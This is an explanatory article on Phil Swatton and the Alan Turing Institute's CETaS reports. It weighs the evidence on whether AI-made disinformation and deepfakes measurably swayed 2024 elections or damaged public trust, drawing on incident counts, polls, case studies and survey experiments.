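# Phil Swatton on whether AI disinformation measurably sways elections

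## Phil Swatton, the two reports and the forecasts they answered

Phil Swatton is a political scientist by training and a data scientist at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. In 2024 he co-authored two reports on AI and elections for the Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a policy research centre. Politicians, security officials and journalists spent much of that year asking whether disinformation made with AI would decide who won. Swatton and his co-authors found no good evidence that it had changed any result, but they did find early signs that it was confusing voters and reducing people's trust in what they saw online.

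### Training and authorship

Swatton came to the subject from the study of voters. According to his CV, he took a degree in international relations and politics at Keele, followed by a master's at the University of Essex and a PhD in Government there. His thesis, *Three Essays on the Measurement of Political Ideology*, is about measuring people's beliefs from their survey answers. One essay deals with acquiescence bias, the tendency of some respondents to agree with any statement they are given. If every statement leans the same way, this tendency skews the scores in that direction, and Swatton worked out a correction for British data. The other essays concern age and political belief across Europe, and the positions of social democratic parties on the EU.

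He joined the Turing in October 2022, in the unit listed on his industry *CV* as the Applied Research Centre for Defence and Security. Most of his papers there are technical, on subjects such as making a language model forget selected material. In November 2025 Swatton (2025) announced a preprint on predicting how individuals vote, rather than on disinformation. In it, models built on British voters' ideology did somewhat better than models built on their demographics, which were barely better than assuming that everybody backs the largest party.

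CETaS published three papers on AI and elections in 2024, and Swatton co-wrote two of them. *AI-Enabled Influence Operations: The Threat to the UK General Election*, by Sam Stockwell, Megan Hughes, Swatton and Katie Bishop, came out in May. *AI-Enabled Influence Operations: Safeguarding Future Elections* followed in November. In *Research*, the publication list on his website, Swatton credits the November paper to Stockwell, Hughes, himself, A. Zhang, J. Hall KC and a contributor listed only as Kieran.

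The September paper on the UK and European elections is a different case. Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, a submission to a parliamentary committee in January 2025, cites it as his own work alone, and it does not appear on Swatton's list. The distinction is easy to lose, because all three papers share a main title and reach similar conclusions. But some of the figures that circulate under the Turing's name, among them a count of 16 viral cases in the UK campaign, come from Stockwell's September paper. (A viral case, for CETaS, is an item of AI-generated content that the researchers counted because it spread widely.)

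Stockwell, a research associate at CETaS, was lead author throughout. He presented the May findings at a press briefing, described in the Science Media Centre's *AI deepfakes and election misinformation*, and gave the quotations when the later papers came out. He was the sole author of a follow-up on the 2025 elections, *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025).

Swatton has said much less publicly. His website lists the two reports without comment, and his Bluesky posts from November 2025 are about the preprint and survey methods. News stories on the May and September papers quote Stockwell, and sometimes the centre's director, but not Swatton. His view is therefore available only in texts he co-authored, and the bylines don't show which arguments were his.

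### Two claims

The position has two parts, and they need different kinds of evidence.

In *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin reviews the November report and quotes its summary of the earlier work, which found no evidence that AI-enabled disinformation had "measurably altered an election result" in places including the UK and Taiwan. The researchers then examined the American presidential election. They found more viral disinformation made with AI than in the year's earlier votes, though still a moderate amount, and again found no evidence that it had measurably altered the result.

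Disinformation is false or misleading content that somebody spreads on purpose, unlike misinformation, which is spread without that intent. An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape what the public thinks or does, and it is "AI-enabled" when its organisers use AI to make or spread the content. Deepfakes, the best-known product, are realistic video, audio or images made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Influence operations also still use cruder methods. Writing after the British vote, in Open Forum's *No anarchy in the UK*, Stockwell noted that only a few of the suspicious automated accounts in that campaign shared AI-generated content. Most were astroturfing, which means using masses of fake or automated accounts to make a candidate or a view look more popular than it is.

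An effect on an election is measurable if it changes the result enough for the available data to detect the change and attribute it to a cause. A fake recording that moved a few hundred votes in a safe seat would not meet that standard, even if it really did move them. Saying that AI had no measurable effect is therefore a weaker claim than saying it had no effect, and the researchers' phrasing varies a little. In May they saw "limited evidence" of an effect on results. In September Stockwell told Carter, in *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*, that there "remains no evidence". In January 2025 he told Parliament that CETaS had found no *conclusive* evidence of a meaningful impact. These statements all describe what the researchers could find. Stockwell also gave MPs two reasons to think the effect really was small: AI accounted for little of the misleading content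 in circulation compared with, for example, false statements by politicians and influencers, and the people who consumed deepfakes often agreed with them already.

The second claim is about the information ecosystem, the sources, platforms and habits through which people learn about public affairs and decide what to trust. The researchers did report harm to it, or at least the beginnings of harm. Stockwell's article after the July vote describes audiences unsure whether a clip was authentic, and spikes of online abuse against the politicians depicted in the fakes. He feared that such abuse would put people off standing for office. Tech Brew's *What happened to the AI election* (2024) quotes him on AI "polluting our information environment" and also reports his statement that proof of an effect on results was lacking.

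Voters can also mistake real recordings for fakes. Once they know that fakes are easy to make, a politician caught out by a genuine recording can call it fake and hope that enough people believe him. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. A politician can benefit from it even if nobody has made a deepfake, as long as the public has heard a great deal about them.

The May report's classification of threats fits the two claims quite well. In TechInformed's summary, campaign threats target voters' behaviour or their attitudes to candidates and issues, which is what the claim about results concerns. Information threats degrade the quality of what voters can find out and damage confidence in the outcome. Infrastructure threats, which get much less attention in the argument that followed, are attacks on the people and systems that run an election, such as AI-written phishing emails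 to officials.

The first claim could hold everywhere and the second could still be true. An election can produce the same winner it would have produced anyway and still leave voters less willing to believe what they see. But evidence of a slow loss of trust is harder to gather than election results, and "early signs" is a modest claim.

### What people expected of 2024

The claim about results was news because many people had expected the opposite. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and 2021 Nobel Peace Prize laureate, gave one of the starkest warnings in a speech in Washington on 5 September 2023. "We'll know whether democracy lives or dies by the end of 2024," she said, according to BenarNews' *Filipina Nobel Prize winner Ressa delivers dire warning for democracy in 2024*. She blamed a "tech-enabled Armageddon".

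That phrase has since become a stock example of panic about AI. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), an essay that judges such fears overblown, puts it first among the early predictions about generative AI. The phrase has a broader meaning in the account of the speech by VOA, the American international broadcaster. Ressa was talking about a crisis that was already under way and that generative AI was making worse. She traced it to technology platforms that compete for attention and spread falsehoods faster than facts. CETaS's finding on results does not really test such a broad forecast.

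Others were more specific. Aza Raskin, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, claimed in a widely viewed video that because of AI "2024 will be the last human election". The Abundance Institute's *Part V* quotes this line in its review of the American vote. In March 2024, Swenson and Chan (2024) reported in *AI is supercharging election disinformation worldwide*, for the Associated Press, that the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, had recently warned that generative AI made it easy for foreign adversaries to interfere. Henry Ajder, a British consultant on deepfakes, told them that the question was no longer whether deepfakes could affect elections but how influential they would be.

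Swenson and Chan's article also contains the other half of the position CETaS researchers later took, a concern about public trust. The experts Swenson and Chan spoke to thought the greatest danger might be that people would lose trust in what they see and hear, and the article raised the possibility that candidates would dismiss real events as AI fabrications. So the 2024 forecasts were not all about stolen elections.

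The forecast with the most institutional weight came from the World Economic Forum. Its *Global Risks 2024* (2024), published on 10 January, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top risk of the next two years. The ranking drew on a September 2023 survey of more than 1,400 experts, policymakers and business leaders. An accompanying article, *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024), quotes the report's warning that false information "may radically disrupt electoral processes in several economies" and describes generative AI as magnifying the risk.

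The top-ranked item covers false information from any source, though many people read the ranking as a prediction about AI. The Forum listed the adverse outcomes of AI technologies separately and ranked them 29th for the same two years.

The public opinion figure that usually appears beside the CETaS findings is 87.4%, the share of people in the UK who said they were concerned about deepfakes affecting election results. Sippy, Enock and colleagues (2024), from another group at the Turing, reported it in *Behind the Deepfake*. They surveyed 1,403 adults online, using a sample designed to match the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. The 87.4% combines the 54.7% of the sample who were "very" concerned with those who were "somewhat" concerned.

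Sippy and colleagues collected their answers between 31 May and 5 June 2024, just after the first CETaS report came out, so that report cannot have been a reply to them. An earlier YouGov poll, from 2023, had already found more than 70% of people in the UK worried about deepfakes and coming elections. More importantly, Sippy and colleagues' figure measures worry, and people can worry about deepfakes they have rarely seen. To check this, the researchers showed respondents six political deepfakes that had circulated in the UK and five that the researchers had made up, and asked which ones they had come across. On average, 9.1% claimed to have seen a real one and 3.5% an invented one. The researchers took the gap, which they put at 5.7%, as the true rate of recall.

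Specialists were about as worried as the public. Simon and Altay cite a large survey of AI researchers in which 86% were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

### The urgency of the May report

The first CETaS report was partly a corrective to the alarming forecasts, but it was also a call for emergency action. CETaS published it on 29 May 2024, five weeks before the general election of 4 July. Horton (2024) covered it that day in *Time running out to counter AI threats before election*, a headline that fairly captured its tone. The researchers urged Ofcom, the communications regulator, and the Electoral Commission, which oversees British elections, to act in the little time left.

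The report recommended that the two regulators draw up guidelines on how parties should use AI in their campaigns, ask the parties for voluntary agreements, and require clear labels on AI-generated election material. With the press regulator IPSO, they were to advise the media on reporting content that was, or might be, fake, especially on polling day. The report also called for government bodies to work with local election officials, media outlets and social media companies to rehearse for a deepfake attack on a candidate, and for a live repository of AI-generated material from recent elections.

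The list drew on a timeline of what might go wrong and when. Before the vote, the authors expected smears and false claims that a candidate had withdrawn. During polling, they expected confusion about how, where and when to vote, and afterwards premature declarations of victory and fabricated evidence of fraud. They also thought electoral law was ambiguous enough to encourage abuse, such as using a chatbot to invent endorsements for a campaign.

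"That's why it's so important for regulators to act quickly before it's too late," Stockwell said. Alexander Babuta, the director of CETaS, cautioned that "we shouldn't overplay the idea that our elections are no longer secure", and in the same sentence asked for action to make them resilient. The Independent's *Action needed to protect election from AI disinformation, study says* also carried his statement.

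That is consistent, because a regulator can reasonably prepare for something that has not happened yet, and much of the case for acting rested on trust and on gaps in the law, where the researchers thought the damage had already started. The tone fits poorly, though, with the May report's observation, as described by TechInformed, that examples of misuse were scarce but mainstream media often amplified them, which inflated public anxiety about AI and elections. By January 2025 Stockwell was advising MPs to avoid too much negative speculation about AI, because it could itself damage confidence in election outcomes.

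## Evidence from elections: incident counts, polls and viral deepfakes

CETaS based its finding about election results on several kinds of evidence. The researchers counted the elections in which AI-made disinformation appeared, and later counted the individual items. They also compared results with what polls had led people to expect. For the American election, they commissioned an analysis of how three deepfakes spread. None of these methods tracks whether individual people changed their votes, so how strongly the evidence supports the finding depends on how small an effect each method could have detected.

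### Counting elections and viral items

The May report's best-known figure comes from a review of 112 national elections. UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute warns of AI threats to general election* (2024) reports that the researchers found examples of AI-enabled interference in 19 of them, or 17%. In *Ticking Time Bomb*, Stockwell and Babuta (2024) cited the 112 elections while warning against fears that AI would directly affect results.

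But the 112 included elections "forthcoming in 2024" as well as those since January 2023. The report came out in May, so many of those campaigns had barely begun, and the researchers could hardly have found much interference in them. TechInformed dropped this qualification and described all 112 simply as elections since January 2023. To illustrate the difference it makes, suppose that 60 of the elections had already taken place and that all 19 cases came from those 60. The rate would then be 32%, almost double. (The 60 is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic and does not come from CETaS.)

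The count of 19 may have the same problem. CETaS's account of the British campaign, in The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024), mentions similar findings from "18 other elections since January 2023". That would make sense if the researchers had already counted the UK among the 19 in May, before it voted. In any case, an election can make the list because of one crude clip or a long foreign operation, so the share of elections affected shows how widespread the misuse was but gives very little indication of how much of it voters saw.

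Stockwell's September paper counted confirmed viral cases of AI-generated content. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) gives the totals for June and July 2024 as 16 in the UK general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. Most of the viral British material came from members of the public, who made candidates appear to say things they hadn't said and often said they were joking or trolling. In one clumsy foreign operation, CopyCop, which had links to a Russian disinformation network, the operators used chatbots to rewrite real news stories with a pro-Russian slant. They left their prompts in many of the articles, which drew little engagement, although Russian media influencers shared some of them with tens of thousands of users.

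Counting only "confirmed" and "viral" items keeps the total down, because researchers have to find an item, establish that someone made it with AI and judge that it spread widely. In his *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, Stockwell told MPs that CETaS had monitored "open-source literature" on the British campaign. Researchers who rely on published material will probably miss a fake that circulated only in private WhatsApp groups.

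For *Visual Misinformation and Election Campaigns* (2025), Anstead and Cammaerts of the London School of Economics set up dummy accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X to follow prominent figures on the left or the right. Their assistants checked the feeds every day. In the UK they collected 161 pieces of visual misinformation and classed 41% (about 66) as AI-generated, four times the CETaS total.

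The two totals are compatible because Anstead and Cammaerts also counted items that had not gone viral or were not meant to deceive. They classed 52% of their British sample as satire or humour, and 76% as not credible, meaning that even an inattentive user was unlikely to be taken in. So there was much more AI-made political material than the 16 cases, but most of it probably fooled nobody. In the American sample, however, they judged 69% of the AI-generated items credible, compared with 16% of the rest. They caution that none of their samples is representative, partly because the dummy accounts never liked or shared anything and so gave the platforms' algorithms less data than a real user would.

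An even broader definition produces a much higher figure. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body based in Switzerland, recorded every reported political use of generative AI in the 50 countries that held competitive elections in 2024, and found incidents in 80% of them (IPIE 2025). This is not directly comparable with the 17% from CETaS, because the panel counted countries over a full year and looked for any use of AI, whereas CETaS looked for interference. Candidates and parties were behind a quarter of the incidents, and foreign actors behind a fifth. The panel classed 69% of incidents as having a harmful role, based on how reports portrayed them. When it announced the findings, the panel acknowledged that AI's effect on any particular election remained difficult to measure.

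### Results against polls

Incident counts can't show whether anyone's vote changed, so the May report also compared election results with expectations. The researchers found limited evidence that AI had stopped a favourite from winning, and no clear evidence that results had differed significantly from the polls.

This is a sensible first check. If AI fakes were overturning elections, we would expect favourites to lose in places where the fakes had spread. A large effect repeated across several countries would be hard to miss.

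A small effect would be easy to miss. TechInformed reports that fake audio clips of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, had drawn 1.5 million views after appearing in October 2023. If every view came from a different British voter, which is a generous assumption, and 1% of those voters switched parties as a result, that would be 15,000 votes, or about 23 in each of the UK's 650 constituencies. This is roughly 0.05% of the votes cast in July 2024, whereas a typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. No poll could detect such a change, and it would not have affected who governed, because Labour won a huge majority.

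The same 15,000 votes would matter more if they were concentrated in marginal seats. Spread over 30 of them, they come to 500 each, enough to decide a close contest. Stockwell warned MPs that fake recordings might target key marginals in future. He also thought local and regional elections were more vulnerable than national ones, since voters may be more open-minded about the candidates and fewer fact-checkers are watching.

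Timing also weakens the comparison. The Starmer clips appeared nine months before the election. If they had done him lasting damage, every poll of the campaign would have reflected it, and the result could still have matched the final polls. The method works best for a fake released in the last few days, after the pollsters have finished. Even then, polls can be wrong for ordinary reasons, so a surprise result would not prove that a fake had caused it.

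Failing to find an effect is evidence against it only to the extent that the search would have detected it. The CETaS comparison could have detected a swing of several points in a number of countries, so it is reasonable evidence that nothing on that scale happened. It provides almost no evidence about whether a few thousand votes shifted, because it could not have detected a change that small.

Other reviewers came to similar conclusions in 2024. The Oxford Internet Institute saw little evidence that AI had significantly influenced the past year's election results. In *AI-pocalypse Now?*, an analysis for the Munich Security Conference, Carr and Köhler (2024) judged AI disinformation "both less prevalent and less impactful than widely expected". This agreement is some evidence, but it would be stronger if each had collected new data on voters.

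In his own comments on the November report, Stockwell said "We should be reassured that there's a lack of evidence", then called for researchers to have urgent access to data from social media platforms (National Technology News, *Alan Turing Institute urges action after widespread election disinformation campaigns*). According to intersec (2025), one of the report's main proposals is to require platforms to provide such data.

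### Who spread the American deepfakes, and who saw them

Besides the polls, the researchers had two reasons to expect a small effect. The volume of AI content was low, and its audiences already agreed with it. Their most detailed evidence on how such content spreads comes from the American election, where CETaS commissioned tracking data on three of the most prominent deepfakes. Gilbert + Tobin describe the results for two of them.

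One viral deepfake was a parody video of Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate. The ten most influential accounts that shared it all belonged to prominent Americans with right-leaning views. All ten had shared misleading content before, and none showed signs of being a bot. The video's spread peaked after Elon Musk, who had publicly backed Donald Trump, reposted it.

The other fake showed a Secret Service agent smirking during the attempt to assassinate Trump. Its ten most influential sharers included three news providers and a fact-checking organisation. They clearly described it as a deepfake, but their coverage seems to have helped it spread.

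CETaS concluded that such material "more likely consolidated pre-existing beliefs" than swayed large numbers of undecided voters. That is plausible for the Harris video, but the tracking data cover the people who shared it, and its viewers' beliefs can only be inferred from them. An account as large as Musk's and news reports both reach many people who don't share his politics.

The argument about audiences who already agreed also has a gap. A fake that changes nobody's mind can still make a lukewarm supporter angry enough to vote. If it does this more on one side than the other, it changes the vote totals.

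The argument about low volume has a similar limit, since deepfakes are the AI content people notice most easily. The November report also described a campaign that used AI-enhanced software to create fake profiles on X, which could write posts and like, repost and comment on each other's posts. Readers have no obvious way to tell that a machine wrote a short comment.

In a survey that Gilbert + Tobin mention, 48% of American respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their decision about whom to vote for. If deepfakes had moved anything like half the electorate in one direction, the polls would have shown it. But "influenced" covers much more than switching sides. A Trump supporter who enjoyed the Harris parody and a Harris supporter whom it infuriated could both truthfully say that it had influenced them without changing their votes.

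People are also poor judges of what caused their own choices, and some don't know what they have seen. In the British survey by Sippy and colleagues, a few respondents claimed to remember deepfakes that the researchers had invented. Acquiescence bias, which Swatton studied in his thesis, could also have raised the 48% figure, depending on how the question was worded. The figure could also be too low, because a voter may absorb a false claim without knowing where it came from. It shows that many Americans felt deepfakes had influenced them, but it doesn't measure how many votes changed or who gained.

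### Slovakia and Turkey, 2023

The hardest case for the CETaS finding is the Slovak parliamentary election of 30 September 2023. Two days before the vote, an audio clip began to circulate. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the election with Monika Tódová, a well-known journalist. Both quickly denied that it was real, but Slovakia bans media discussion of election developments in the final two days, which made the clip harder to rebut. Exit polls put Progressive Slovakia ahead, but it lost with 18% of the vote to 23% for Smer, the party of Robert Fico, who had promised to stop military aid to Ukraine. The Dial's *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) claimed that a "digitally altered video" had swung the election, although the clip was audio.

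De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) dispute this reading in *Beyond the deepfake hype*. They argue that many of Fico's supporters distrusted pollsters and would not talk to them, so the polls probably understated his support. Tomáš Valášek, vice-president of Progressive Slovakia, gave a similar explanation in The Times' *Was Slovakia election the first swung by deepfakes?* (2023). He added that, according to the party's own analysis, it had done better than Smer at winning over undecided voters in the last days of the campaign. His party lost and had good reason to blame the deepfake, so his doubts deserve some weight.

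Exit polls are the wrong baseline for measuring the clip's effect, because they ask people how they have just voted. Anyone the clip had turned against Šimečka should already appear in them as a vote for someone else. Polls taken before the clip appeared are a better baseline. Seven firms completed their final surveys before then, and Smer led in five of them. Its average lead across the seven was about 2.6 points, and it won by 5. Deloy (2023), in *Robert Fico's Direction-Social Democracy (Smer-SD) leads the general elections in Slovakia*, likewise reports that Smer won as the polls had forecast, but by a larger margin than expected.

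That leaves about 2.4 points to explain. The clip, reluctant respondents and ordinary late decisions may each account for some of them. The firms' estimates also differed by far more than that. Two had Smer narrowly behind, while another had it more than nine points ahead.

The size of the audience is just as uncertain. Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, wrote that tens of thousands of people had heard the clip. An information security expert told The Times it was hundreds of thousands. The Fulcrum's *Slovakia's election deep fakes show how AI could be a danger* refers to millions, though that figure also covers a second fake, in which Šimečka seemed to promise higher beer prices.

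Smer finished about 148,000 votes ahead. The clip would have had to move some 74,000 people from Progressive Slovakia to Smer to create that lead by persuasion alone. If 300,000 people heard it, that is about one listener in four, which is hard to believe for a single recording that both speakers had disowned.

Even an effect too small to change which party came first, or for any poll to detect, could have produced a different government. Fico's coalition needed the ten seats of the nationalist SNS for its majority, and the SNS cleared the 5% threshold to enter parliament by roughly 19,000 votes. De Nadal and Jančárik do not suggest that the clip helped the SNS.

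The clip may also have worked by mobilising people who already disliked Šimečka, a possibility that Veronika Hincová Frankovská of the Slovak fact-checking organisation Demagog SK raised with The Times. In *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation*, Afifi asserts that the fake played a key role in galvanising disenchanted voters, but admits that the analysis is speculative because data is lacking. Turnout rose by 2.6 points from the previous election, though it can rise for many reasons.

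De Nadal and Jančárik don't rule out that the clip had an effect. They note that it seems to have spread widely on pro-Fico Telegram channels, where outsiders can't easily measure an audience, and that prominent politicians shared it. Over half of Slovaks already believed false stories about election manipulation, so for many listeners the clip confirmed an existing suspicion. That fits the CETaS explanation, but it also helps to explain why the clip spread. The evidence makes it unlikely that the recording decided who came first, but does not show that it had no effect.

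In *Targets, Objectives, and Emerging Tactics of Political Deepfakes* (2024), the security intelligence company Recorded Future lists 82 deepfakes of public figures from 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. It writes that deepfakes have had "tangible impacts" on elections, meaning withdrawn candidacies and damaged reputations. It did not measure votes, and the largest group in its dataset, 26.8%, consists of financial scams that used a politician's face.

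Recorded Future's main example of a withdrawal is Muharrem İnce, who pulled out of Turkey's presidential election in May 2023, two months before the period its dataset covers, after the release of an alleged sex tape. İnce himself said the tape was probably a deepfake, and by then he was polling below 2%. If he was right, a fake helped to drive a candidate out of the race, and checking only whether the favourite won would have missed it. Recorded Future has a commercial interest in the threat, which is a reason to check its claims carefully, but most of its disagreement with CETaS here comes from their different definitions of impact.

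### Elections since 2024

In November 2025, Stockwell reviewed how people had misused AI in that year's national elections, of which more than 100 were scheduled. He described financial scams, attempts to change results by keeping voters at home, and disinformation sophisticated enough to make debunking harder. He found that some political parties were making matters worse, as were "data-poisoning" attacks, in which people plant false material for chatbots to absorb and repeat.

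These tactics are harder to detect with the methods used in 2024. A poisoned chatbot gives its false answer privately to one person at a time, so there may be no viral item to count. A recording that persuades people to stay at home may not change which party they prefer, and a poll that measures only party support would miss its effect.

The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026) reports that Dutch researchers found relatively little AI content in the Dutch election of October 2025, in line with the earlier pattern, but that some deepfake posts drew 23 times as much engagement as standard political posts. The Observatory's summary calls the content "highly effective" on this basis, but people may have reacted to the posts because they liked them, hated them or wanted to point out that they were fake. The researchers judged the election fundamentally fair.

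All of this research predates the American midterms of November 2026, which consisted of hundreds of separate contests. Many were in smaller districts, where a few thousand votes can decide the winner and few outsiders check what circulates.

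## Evidence of damage to trust and the information ecosystem

The CETaS researchers also reported that voters were unsure whether political material was real, that trust in online sources was suffering, that people were calling genuine material fake, and that abuse of the politicians shown in deepfakes might deter others from standing for office. They had direct evidence for some of these harms and inferred the rest.

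### Confusion and falling trust

Stockwell told MPs that "some users" had expressed confusion about whether the election material they saw was authentic, because AI-generated content can look realistic. He expected the problem to make fact-checkers' work harder long after the vote. According to Carter, the September paper also described voters mixing up legitimate political content with AI-generated material.

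This is evidence that some people were confused, but not of how many. Commenters are a small part of a clip's audience, and someone who asks whether a video is real may simply be careful. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Impact of Disinformation* describes the same campaign very differently, reporting that British citizens easily identified and dismissed viral fakes. One of its examples is a video of Nigel Farage, leader of the right-wing populist party Reform UK, playing the game Minecraft and preparing to blow up Rishi Sunak's virtual house. Few people would take that for real footage, so it is a poor guide to how they would handle a plausible audio recording.

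In mid-2024, Sippy and colleagues surveyed the British public and found that most respondents were not confident they could detect a deepfake, but most still trusted audiovisual content online. This complicates CETaS's argument because it suggests that many people doubted their own judgement without doubting what they watched.

A single survey can't show whether trust was rising or falling, though. In September 2024 Stockwell told Carter he was worried about a "persistent erosion of confidence" in the authenticity of what people see online. To show this, researchers would have to ask the same question repeatedly and separate the effect of AI from everything else that makes people distrust what they read. Stockwell's evidence to Parliament cites no survey of that kind.

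More recent British figures point to widespread unease. Full Fact (2026), a fact-checking charity, describes growing uncertainty about what to trust. It found that only 3% of the public can "very easily" tell whether an online video is genuine, as reported in Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026). This figure may be less alarming than it sounds, because it presumably counts only the people who chose the most confident answer. Cooke (2026) reported an Opinium poll for the think tank Demos, in which 30% of voters said they had seen a deepfake or other AI-generated item about a politician or candidate in the run-up to the May 2026 elections. That wording would also cover harmless or clearly labelled material, and some respondents were probably wrong about what they had seen, though mistaking genuine footage for AI would itself be a sign of confusion.

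### Abuse of politicians

The evidence of harassment is more concrete. CETaS had already reported in The Strategist that there were spikes in online abuse. Stockwell told MPs about deepfake pornography of female politicians, citing an investigation that Channel 4 News published three days before the vote. Many of the politicians said they felt distressed and "sick".

The clips harmed these women whether or not any voter believed them, so this claim doesn't depend on measuring public opinion. But Stockwell classed the pornography as separate from mis- and disinformation, so the best-documented harm is only loosely related to the reports' main subject. He was also more tentative about deterrence, writing that there "may" be a chilling effect on women's willingness to stand if such cases continued. To test this, researchers would need to find people who had considered standing but decided against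 it, and ask them why. Even then, it would be hard to isolate AI's contribution, because politicians received plenty of abuse before deepfakes existed.

### Genuine material called fake

In July 2024 President Joe Biden gave a televised address about his decision to leave the presidential race. Some people claimed that the genuine address was fake, citing his supposedly unnatural skin colour. Gilbert + Tobin describe this as one of several high-profile cases in the November report in which people wrongly attributed real events to AI. CETaS thought such cases both reflected public mistrust and added to it. People learn to treat odd skin tones as one sign of a deepfake, but television lighting and make-up can also produce them, so viewers who rely on this sign may reject real footage.

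Mark Matlock stood for Reform UK in the British general election that month. His social media profile picture looked AI-edited, and rumours spread that his candidacy was fake. He was a real person, and he received online abuse because of the rumours. Stockwell, who described the incident to MPs, blamed "overspeculation and hyperbole" about AI for creating an environment where conspiracy theories can thrive.

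That explanation is plausible, but it is an inference from one incident. The picture gave people some reason to be suspicious. British parties have also long fielded "paper candidates" who barely campaign, so a voter could doubt an unfamiliar name without having heard a warning about AI.

Both cases show misplaced suspicion, which a liar could exploit, though nobody here clearly did. Neither is a liar's dividend in the strict sense coined by the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, which requires someone to deny true evidence and gain by it. Biden never denied that his address was real, and he gained nothing when others did. Matlock was telling the truth about himself, and people didn't believe him.

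The phrase "liar's dividend" does not appear in Stockwell's evidence to Parliament or in Gilbert + Tobin's summary of the November report. The nearest equivalent is in Horton's account of the May report, which lists "politicians exploiting AI disinformation for potential electoral gain" among the early signs of damage. That wording could equally describe a politician who shares a fake.

Some American politicians tried to dismiss real evidence in 2024. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, Trump falsely said that AI had generated a crowd of Harris supporters and a montage of his gaffes released by the Lincoln Project, a group that campaigns against him. Mark Robinson, the lieutenant governor of North Carolina, blamed AI after CNN reported that he had made offensive comments on a pornography forum. An expert told a local television station that what Robinson claimed would be "nearly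 impossible". Robinson lost that year's election for governor, but he might have lost by more without the denial.

In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, says he worries more about bad actors dismissing something real as a deepfake than about AI-generated media duping people. Individual cases can show that politicians try this. To find out whether it works, researchers have to compare people who heard the denial with people who did not.

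### Does crying "misinformation" work?

In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes, this election*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) describe experiments they ran to make this comparison. More than 15,000 American adults took part across five studies. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which a politician from either main party had made offensive or embarrassing remarks. In two of the studies, some participants watched the remarks on video and others read a transcript.

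The researchers then randomly varied the politician's response. Some participants saw no response, while others read a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story false and misleading or said the video was a deepfake. In one version the politician stressed that nobody can know what is true with so much misinformation around, and in another the politician attacked opponents. One of the studies also included an apology and a plain denial for comparison. Participants then reported their support for the politician, belief in the story and trust in the media.

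Falsely calling a scandal misinformation helped politicians keep support when the scandal was reported in writing. In one study, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with between 32% and 34% of those who also read a claim of misinformation. Even people from the opposing party became less opposed to the politician. The claim was more effective than silence or an apology, and at least as effective as a plain denial. But if a plain denial works nearly as well, some of the benefit may come from denying the story and have little to do with public awareness of fakes.

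Politicians gained much less from disowning videos. In early 2021, calling a video a deepfake gained them nothing. When the researchers repeated the study in November 2022, the statement that attacked opponents did raise support, but the one about general uncertainty still did not. By then, only 8% of participants had not heard of deepfakes, down from 22%. But the repeat also came just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was high, so the reason for the change is uncertain. Schiff and colleagues think that falsely calling videos deepfakes may become more effective as awareness grows. AI video has also become much more realistic since 2022, so results from that year may understate how easily a politician could now disown a genuine recording.

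These results suggest that Robinson, who faced a written report, was more likely to be believed than Trump, who faced the montage. The experiments offer less support for CETaS's broader concern about trust. The false claims did not reduce participants' trust in the media or consistently reduce belief in the scandals. Some people apparently became more willing to back a politician without deciding that the story was untrue. But each participant saw only one or two such denials, and years of them might have a different effect.

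### A test with newspaper readers

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested more directly how awareness of AI fakes affects trust. They worked with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large and respected German newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 people, nearly all of them subscribers, took a short online quiz. About half were shown three pairs of photographs and tried to identify the AI-generated images. The others tried to identify which countries similar photographs came from. Participants answered 28% of the AI questions correctly, compared with 88% of the country questions.

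The AI quiz raised concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). It also lowered trust in news outlets and social media platforms, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, by about 0.05 standard deviations. The 2025 version of Campante and colleagues' paper put that fall at 0.1, which is also small. Trust in the newspaper fell by roughly 0.02 points, from an average of 2.9 on a scale with a maximum of 3.

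This supports CETaS up to a point, because it shows that doubts about AI images can spread to a reliable source. But the same readers then used the newspaper more. Among the roughly 6,000 whom the researchers could track, daily visits to its website rose by 2.5% over the next three days. After five months, the share who had kept their subscriptions was 1.1 percentage points higher than among those who took the other quiz, or about a third fewer cancellations. Campante and colleagues argue that if AI makes every source less dependable, readers may trust a good newspaper slightly less but need it more, because it can limit the damage better than the alternatives.

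The effect on attitudes may not last. A follow-up survey in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, found no effect on concern or trust. The survey was large enough to rule out a rise in concern like the one in 2025, but for most outlets it could have missed a fall in trust as small as the original one.

These readers also had a dependable news source. The extra visits came from people who already read the paper heavily, while light readers' visits did not change. A study of newspaper subscribers can't rule out that voters who get most of their news from social media would respond to the same doubts by giving up on the news altogether.

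### Two standards of proof

CETaS applied a stricter standard to effects on election results than to effects on trust. For election results, the researchers looked across many countries, compared outcomes with polls and required a measurable change. For trust, they reported damage based on scattered signs of confusion and a few false accusations. They also treated the low volume of viral AI content as a reason to doubt that it had moved many votes, but that low volume should also have limited the number of people it confused.

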